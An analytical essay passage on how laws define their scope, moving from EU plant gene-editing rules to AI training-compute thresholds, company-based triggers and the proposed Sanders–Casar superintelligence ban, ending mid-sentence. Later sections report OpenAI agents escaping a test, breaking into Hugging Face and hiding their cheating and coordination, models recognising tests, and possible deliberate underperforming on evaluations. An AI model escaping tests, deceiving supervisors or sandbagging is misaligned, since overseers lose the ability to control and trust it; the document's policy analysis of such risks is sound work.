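Many summaries present the Regulation as a shift from regulating by technique to regulating by outcome. The law firm newsletter *Plant Gene-Editing Regulation Roundup*, from MoFo, describes a shift towards regulating plants by "their final characteristics". The Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) contrasts the plant's genetic characteristics with "the method used to produce it". The Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes the new system for plants as "based on their characteristics".

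These descriptions are right about an important change. Under the new rules, a regulator examines the finished plant's DNA, and a breeder can obtain an exemption by showing that her particular changes are within the limits. The Court's 2023 test did not allow exemptions on that basis.

The breeding technique still determines whether anyone has to count a plant's genetic changes. A breeder who uses an established form of radiation or chemical treatment can release a plant with thousands of mutations without asking for verification. Authorities must rely on the breeder's account of the technique because no laboratory test can reliably identify the origin of a small mutation.

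The technique used also affects how the regulation treats plants in category 1. Their seed must carry the label "NGT-1", they must be listed in a public database, and organic farmers may not use them. These rules do not apply to a conventional plant with the same DNA.

Even two edited plants with the same DNA can fall into different categories. Suppose a breeder crosses two tomato lines that each contain the maximum of 40 changes, and selects descendants with well over 40. These plants remain in category 1, because the descendants of verified plants need no new count unless someone modifies them further. If she had made all the same changes directly in one plant, it would have fallen into category 2. This treatment of descendants fits the aim of exempting whatever conventional breeding can achieve, since crossing is conventional breeding.

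The numerical limits may exclude fewer plants than the rule against foreign DNA. *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?* applied the 2023 draft to 148 edited plants on their way to market. Fifteen contained foreign DNA and would have stayed under the old law, while 48 lacked the information needed to classify them. Of the remaining 85 plants, 80 would have been in category 1 and five in category 2. The final text has a higher cap but excludes two traits, so the proportions may differ.

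### Changing the criteria

The Commission can amend Annex I by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. It must first publish a report, including a review of the scientific literature, showing that the criteria no longer match what can occur naturally or through conventional breeding. The report must also justify why plants meeting the new criteria would remain equivalent in "similarity of potential risk". ANSES had complained that the Commission's original analysis did not examine risk, so a future amendment will require a justification that the original criteria lacked.

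Parliament or the Council can block an amendment by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by two months. The Commission's power to amend the numerical criteria lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission cannot use it to change the list of excluded traits or the definition of eligible techniques. If scientists invent a method that is neither targeted mutagenesis nor cisgenesis, the Commission cannot bring it into category 1 by changing the numbers, even if the finished plants would meet every limit.

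## AI laws that count training compute

The main AI laws depend on how much compute was used to train a model. Regulators can't determine that amount by examining the finished model, so they have to rely on the developer's records or on information from the companies that supplied the developer's chips. The European gene-editing regulation also sets a numerical limit, but it counts changes that an authority can look for in a plant's DNA.

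### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token, so the usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

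Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10²⁶.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 report by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also describes how to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. These chips can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and Meta reached roughly 40 per cent of that speed. This gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations,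 about 16 per cent above the other estimate. Heim and Koessler thought such differences mattered little, because the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those go into the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute.

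### Thresholds that trigger duties

Every compute threshold in the enacted laws described here triggers duties. A developer may train a model above the threshold but must then tell a regulator, run tests or publish documents.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, report security measures, share results of safety tests |
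| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | For large developers, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

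Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law and imposes similar duties, but adds annual independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed and those closer to existing industry practice became law.

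The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California classifies any general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model", even if it turns out to be mediocre. Its threshold is therefore an entrenched generalisation in Schauer's terms, unlike the European one.

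The revoked American order also had a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought that even a small model could be dangerous if it was trained on certain kinds of data.

### Proposals to cap training runs

Some proposals would ban training above a compute threshold outright. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare those above 10²². Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as that cap would allow. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposed a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Both proposals aim to prevent AI that people cannot control, and the gap between their caps shows how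 little anyone knows about how much compute would create that danger.

A cap that is too low stops harmless research, whereas a reporting threshold that is too low only adds paperwork and tests. A cap that is too high, or becomes too high as training methods improve, allows dangerous training runs. A ban that counts a technique's inputs works only if the technique stops improving, so the institute's draft also restricts research into more efficient training. That research is much harder to inspect than chips are.

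### Why legislators chose compute

The main advantage of compute is early notice, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data, and reserves the chips months ahead. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that European developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. Other measures become available too late for this. For example, nobody can count a model's users until the developer has released it.

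Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it could confirm this to a regulator without revealing how the model works. Meta used up to about 16,000 chips at once to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a developer would have trouble hiding a run of that size from its suppliers and staff. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem and discuss addressing it by protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

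Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage, and it is one for a first filter. But the filter works only as long as dangerous models are expensive to train.

### More models above 10²⁵

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of April 2025, and two above 10²⁶, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. It extends trends from 2017 to 2023 in how much compute developers use and how they divide it among models of different sizes. By the end of 2028, it projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81). It also projects that each year will add more models than the year before.

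These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. Some of the models will be available only in China, and some may generate images or video without counting as general-purpose. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could add to the total. The historical counts are also uncertain, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret and Epoch has to estimate it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train his company's Claude models. If they also overestimated other companies' compute, the published counts of models above the thresholds are too high.

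The trend is still clear enough to be a problem for the AI Act, because the Act's threshold is meant to identify models that rival the most advanced ones, and it cannot do that if 165 models exceed it. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising the European threshold as training runs grow.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run, covering any model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They expected a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify through 2028, close to the number that Erben and colleagues want. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, because a competitor may not have disclosed the largest run. Developers would therefore lose some of the advance notice that makes compute attractive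 as a legal test.

### Capable models below 10²⁶

A fixed threshold can also start to miss models as capable as those it once covered, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a year with about 1.7 × 10²⁵, well below a threshold of 10²⁶.

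| Years after the law sets the threshold | Compute needed to match a model that used 10²⁶ at the start | Compute that would have been needed at the start to match a new 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

The computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of ten in a little over fifteen months. California's governor signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at the end of September 2025. By early December 2026, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had just reached the threshold when he signed, and would have no duties under the law for the new model.

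The sixfold figure is an average based on test scores, and progress may be faster for some abilities or model sizes than for others. The table also shows how little compute a developer needs to match older models, not how much is needed to build the best model of the day. One could have expected the leading models to stay above 10²⁶ operations because their developers would combine better methods with ever larger runs.

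On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

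Heim and Koessler had anticipated the drift but expected it to be gradual. They argued that evasion produces a weaker model, but this holds only if the developer's methods stay the same, so the argument is of little use when methods improve sixfold in a year. Anthropic's models fell below the SB 53 threshold without the company having to evade the law.

Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. A legislature that wants to supervise the leading models, as the European definition suggests, has to raise it as the largest training runs grow. If the concern is a particular level of danger, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, the legislature has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A single number therefore cannot serve both aims for long. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. It could rise, for example,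 if experience shows that models above it are harmless, or if society learns to defend itself against what they can do.

The disclosure is more serious for proposals that depend on monitoring chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, applied it to Plan A, a proposed framework for international control. According to the post, the plan treats publishing better algorithms as safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the newest methods. His figures are informed guesses,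 but his point is right because the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models and may not include the strongest.

### What the count leaves out

Another problem, besides better algorithms, is that developers have begun to give models abilities through computation that a law may not count, or that happens after the count ends.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Much of a student's ability comes from the compute used to train its teacher, but rules on training compute typically count only the student's own run. If a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it private, and uses it to train a student with 3 × 10²⁵, it can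 release a model that has much of a frontier model's ability but only a tenth of the teacher's compute under those rules.

New York's legislature anticipated this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Because that clause named another technique, it would have closed this gap but not one opened by a later technique.

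Some companies also have one model write training material for another. Epoch reports that generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute budget. The European Union counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas the 2023 American order did not. Developers also use models to filter data and build practice tasks, and it is less clear how much of that compute belongs in the total.

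A legislature can also include reinforcement learning in the count and still underestimate its effect. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. Epoch believes OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o further training of this kind, probably with less than 10 per cent extra compute. In Epoch's comparison, o1 at its highest setting scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 per cent, and 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 50 per cent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch judged that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference, yet a law that adds up operations counts both kinds of training equally.

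Growth in this stage has also made some sensible advice about measurement out of date. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, because later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total and other companies often repeat it on a finished model, which would have required repeated recounting. By the time Epoch was writing, the compute used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training. In the 2025 report for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model, unless a specific exclusion applies. The new advice is reasonable, but it means that the correct way to measure the trigger changed within about a year while the number in the statute stayed the same.

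The count excludes compute used at run time, when a finished model can reason for longer, try a task many times, or use tools such as a web browser and a program that runs code. Epoch points to Claude Code, in which Anthropic made its model a much better programmer by connecting it to such tools, without more training. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. In March 2026, the institute had found that modest limits understated what models could do in cyberattack tests. A model can therefore become more dangerous because a customer has a larger budget for running it, while its legal status stays the same.

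Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is consistent with such a change. The best score on its index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the acceleration, but pre-training compute alone would be a poor guide to this progress.

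### Are those Claude models "frontier models" in California?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning. On that basis, most Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law.

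The definition counts compute cumulatively, so if a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on one version of a model and then 5 × 10²⁵ on turning it into the next, the second version is a frontier model. The definition's list of what to include does not mention training a teacher model or producing synthetic data. A regulator might argue that a developer "used" that compute to train the student model, but a court could reply, as Justice Mallon did about New Zealand's exemptions, that the drafters listed what they meant to include.

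The law probably still covers Anthropic itself, because a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train at least one frontier model. According to the National Law Review, frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular assessments of the risks from using their models. But the transparency and incident reporting requirements apply only to frontier models, so a covered company can release a very capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations without having to report on it, though it may choose to.

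The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Legislators therefore knew that the threshold could miss dangerous models. They expected the gap to appear among small or lagging developers, but within a year of the law taking effect it had appeared in leading models from one of the largest companies.

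McCandlish also blamed the threshold for a more public failure. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

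The incident is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than McCandlish suggests. SB 53 limits "critical safety incidents" mainly to those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the definition, however much compute the model had used. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill defined incidents more widely, but it also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly on the grounds that a focus on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

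### Adding a revenue test

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a revenue test to the definition of a "large developer" to avoid overburdening start-ups. Under the committee's version, a company had to exceed both the compute threshold and $100 million in annual revenue. The enacted law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Frontier developers below that revenue threshold still have to report on their models but don't have to publish a safety framework.

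If a law requires developers to meet a revenue test as well as a compute threshold, the revenue test can only shrink the group that the law covers. Arkansas's cloning definition is similarly narrow because it requires both nuclear transfer and a nearly identical genome. The revenue test helps limit coverage as more models pass the compute threshold, but it doesn't extend the law to capable models below it.

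Anthropic's proposal uses the revenue test differently, to keep a lower compute threshold from reaching many modest companies. Since June 2026, IT之家 reports, the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can afford the paperwork. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he has no access to the competitors' data. The proposal would bring more Claude models under the law, so it isn't an obvious attempt to burden competitors.

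Legislators would also have to lower the threshold repeatedly. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of gains, and legislators often need that long to pass an amendment.

### Rules aimed at companies instead of models

Some proposals would regulate the developer, however much compute its individual models take to train. Epoch suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments about which operations to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for this approach at length and suggests using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Such a definition identifies the developers most likely to produce something dangerous, without naming a technique, outcome or purpose, and leaves the regulator to examine whatever they make.

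Covering companies according to their spending has advantages for a technology that changes quickly. A company's spending does not fall sixfold because its researchers find a better algorithm. The company remains covered when it distils a model, moves its effort into reinforcement learning, or uses a powerful system internally without releasing it. Auditors already know how to measure spending and revenue.

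The main risk is missing a small developer with an efficient method. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was already well below the European threshold, and a group with modest funds might one day train something similar but more dangerous, or cheaply modify someone else's powerful published model. Company triggers also cover harmless products from large companies, unless the law limits its duties to their most capable models. Drafters would then need a way to identify those models, and compute is one of the few measures that work before training.

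A revenue threshold can miss a company that develops a technology long before earning money from it. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product, so a $500 million revenue threshold would not cover it. A California ballot measure that the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January avoids this problem by counting valuation, capital raised or expenditure. It would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies" that meet such a financial test, do substantial research in the state, and develop or control systems above a capability threshold that the commission would set. Because all three conditions would have to hold, the commission could not regulate any company until it had decided how to measure what the company's systems can do.

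The Governor of California has since made a broader proposal. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A rule for every AI company needs no compute threshold to decide who must follow it, but its drafters would have to define "AI company" and decide whether the term includes a two-person business that adapts a published model to answer customers' emails. Schuett's objection that "artificial intelligence" is too vague and broad to set the scope of a law would apply here too.

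## AI bans and limits that name capabilities

Legislators could restrict AI systems by what they can do instead of by the number of operations used to train them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took this approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human thinking. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying it, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

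### What the bill would prohibit

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one of them. The first covers AI that can equal or outdo human thinking across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

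The sponsors seem to have narrowed the comparison with people before introducing the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, a system that only equals people would be lawful, and so would one that beats them at a broad range of tasks but not at most tasks.

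The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by technique as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The sponsors defined the restriction that had to work immediately by compute, and used capabilities to define the one they wanted to be permanent. The European Union uses the same compute threshold, but only to trigger duties.

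A third group of provisions covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls them. These include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and give "uplift" to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the system than with other available help, such as textbooks and a search engine.

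### Do the systems of late 2026 qualify?

| Clause | Leading systems of late 2026 | What someone would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10²⁵ or more operations | Many qualify | Which operations to count |
| Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks (summary) | Probably qualify | Which people and which tasks |
| Beat people in most domains or tasks (bill, as reported) | Arguable | How to divide thinking into domains |
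| Can easily be modified to do so (summary) | Arguable | Who would do the modifying |
| Can disempower humanity | No public evidence that they qualify | What would count as evidence |
| Can deceive humans | Qualify | Whether the deception must be serious |

The comparison with people depends first on whether the standard is an average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist in each field. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had outscored most human candidates on many academic and professional exams. If the standard is average performance, GPT-4, now more than three years old, arguably met the summary's definition.

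Newer systems come much closer to meeting stricter readings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the longest programming task a model can do reliably, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its estimate was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI has since trained a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. A prosecutor who had to show that such systems match people across a broad range of tasks would have a strong case.

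The reported wording, "most domains or tasks", is harder to apply because there is no agreed list of cognitive domains. Suppose the department listed 100 tasks and a system beat its human comparison group on 55. The system would count as superintelligence. If the department then merged ten of the programming tasks into one, the system would beat people on 46 of 91, barely over half. Merging two more could make the same system lawful.

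The phrase "can easily be modified" raises a different difficulty, because applying it means judging a system that does not yet exist. OpenAI is thought to have turned GPT-4o into the much stronger o1 with less than 10 per cent extra training compute, but doing so also took research that outsiders had not done. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot know what modifications other people will discover, and cannot recall the model afterwards. The phrase does close a loophole, because without it a company could build a prohibited system and disable one ability before an inspection.

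The disempowerment clause describes a harm directly, as an outcome definition should. Nobody has shown that a current system could disempower humanity. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. An AI trying to seize power would need to be able to break into systems, coordinate and hide its actions, among many other abilities. Whether it could succeed would also depend on how many copies were running, what they could access and how well people defended themselves. The clause treats the ability to disempower humanity as a fixed property of the system, so it does not specify what circumstances the department should assume.

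The summary's reference to "undermining" the US government makes the standard much easier to meet. A system that could break into one federal agency might undermine the government in some sense without threatening humanity. A court would probably interpret this example in light of the words before it, but a drafter could remove the example instead.

Some of the precursor characteristics are already common. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to deceive their supervisors, and a poker program that bluffs deceives its human opponents. A coding agent that rewrites the software controlling its own tools arguably modifies its own functions. Schuett's proposed wording on self-improvement would similarly have covered a chess program. Weapons uplift is less certain. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant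 help with such weapons, but a criminal court could not convict on that kind of doubt.

Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. If the bill bans every system that can deceive people, it bans many existing assistants, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's statement that it would not pause all AI. Treating the characteristics as reasons for closer inspection would make more sense. The early summary is consistent with that approach, since it describes the new agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

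### Who would decide

Under the bill, companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. In their summary, the sponsors promise "model review processes" but do not name a test, a score or a human comparison group.

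The department could supply those details in its rules. In Kaplow's terms, Congress would enact a standard and the department would turn it into something closer to a rule. Until then, a developer would have to guess how officials might read "most domains", and a jury would make the final decision in a prosecution. American courts are wary of criminal statutes whose meaning people have to guess, and tend to resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

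Prosecutors might find it easier to charge an attempt, since the summary would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. They would generally have to show that the defendant intended to build superintelligence and took a substantial step towards it, but not that the system worked. Some companies have publicly announced that intention. The offence would then depend largely on purpose, and a company could reduce its legal risk by describing its goals more modestly.

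Supporters mostly defend the bill by citing the danger of waiting for better definitions. Sanders told reporters it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they acknowledge they are losing control. Casar objected to relying on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

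If the sponsors are right about the danger, a definition that covers too much is better than one that covers too little. That is a good argument for an immediate pause based on compute, which developers can apply without settling these questions. It is a weaker argument for the permanent ban, because a developer that wants to comply still has to know where the ban begins. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who shares the sponsors' worry, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

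Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls rely heavily on tracking enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. The permanent AI ban does not depend on chips or compute, the nearest equivalents in AI.

### Superintelligence as a political demand

The bill follows a campaign that called for a ban but did not try to draft one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement. According to the Wikipedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support. Signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur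 Richard Branson and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform *all* humans on essentially *all* cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary sets a much lower bar, since it requires only that AI match people across a broad range of tasks. A signer could therefore support the statement and still think the summary's definition is too broad.

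The statement's vagueness would be a problem in court but is useful in a petition, because people can agree that something should not exist while disagreeing about exactly what counts as that thing. The statement also devotes more words to the conditions for ending the ban than to what the ban covers. A legislature that adopted those conditions would have to decide who measures scientific consensus and how much public support counts as strong.

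In March 2026, a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) had already cited the statement among its reasons for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. The bill had a very different trigger, the construction of a data centre, which it defined by its buildings, equipment and other stationary structures. An official can see whether someone is putting up a building, but a new data centre may serve medical research as well as an attempt at superintelligence.

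### Capabilities compared with the best existing model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, so the test does not require comparing machines with people. When deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission can consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

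A relative definition stays current without amendment, because the level that counts as high-impact rises each time a leading developer releases a stronger model. That suits a regulator who wants to supervise whichever models are most advanced, because people understand their dangers least.

Defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models works less well when the concern is a particular danger. For example, a model released in 2026 might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2028 it may be too far behind the best models to meet the definition, but it can still carry out the same attacks, and more people may have copies. The definition also doesn't specify how close to the most advanced models a model must be. A strict reading of "match or exceed" would cover only the very best models at any time, while the compute presumption covers many more.

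As a ban, the relative definition would prohibit every model that matched or exceeded the best one recorded, so developers could not advance at all, whether the best existing model was dangerous or harmless. The Sanders–Casar comparison with human performance at least uses a standard that changes slowly, but the department would have to specify whether the humans may use AI.

### Why a test can miss a capability

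To apply any of these definitions, someone has to find out what a model can do. A successful test shows that the model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool the model needed. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. Tests that do too little of it can understate what a model can do, as the British institute found with cyberattack tests run under modest compute limits.

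In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, noted that every governance approach based on capabilities relies on accurate evaluations, and warned that evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and "getting harder to measure". One general reason is that tests become too easy as models improve. If the longest task in a test takes a person two days and a model completes nearly everything, testers know that it can manage two-day tasks but not whether it could manage a month's work. Writing longer tasks is slow and requires paying people to attempt them for comparison.

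A model may also recognise a test and perform differently. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. A model that deliberately underperformed could hide an ability that a law prohibits. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked GPT-5 for this by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

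That approach works only if the model's reasoning shows what it is doing and the developer answers honestly. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate with a voluntary evaluation, but a developer that could face prison if its answers showed it had built an illegal system would have reasons to say as little as possible. A ban that depends on capability tests may therefore make those tests less reliable, unless inspectors have their own access to the model.

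A ban on *developing* superintelligence also has to work before anyone can test the finished system, like an embryo law that depends on potential. Developers can test versions of a model saved during training and stop if the results are alarming. But reinforcement learning and new tools can add abilities later. And by the time a test detects a prohibited capability, the developer has already built what the law was meant to prevent.

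### Pretraining loss, between input and outcome

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a program to predict a very large body of data. He suggests measuring how well models predict, which developers can track throughout the main training run. He wants developers to compare their results and use them in shared safety standards.

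Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

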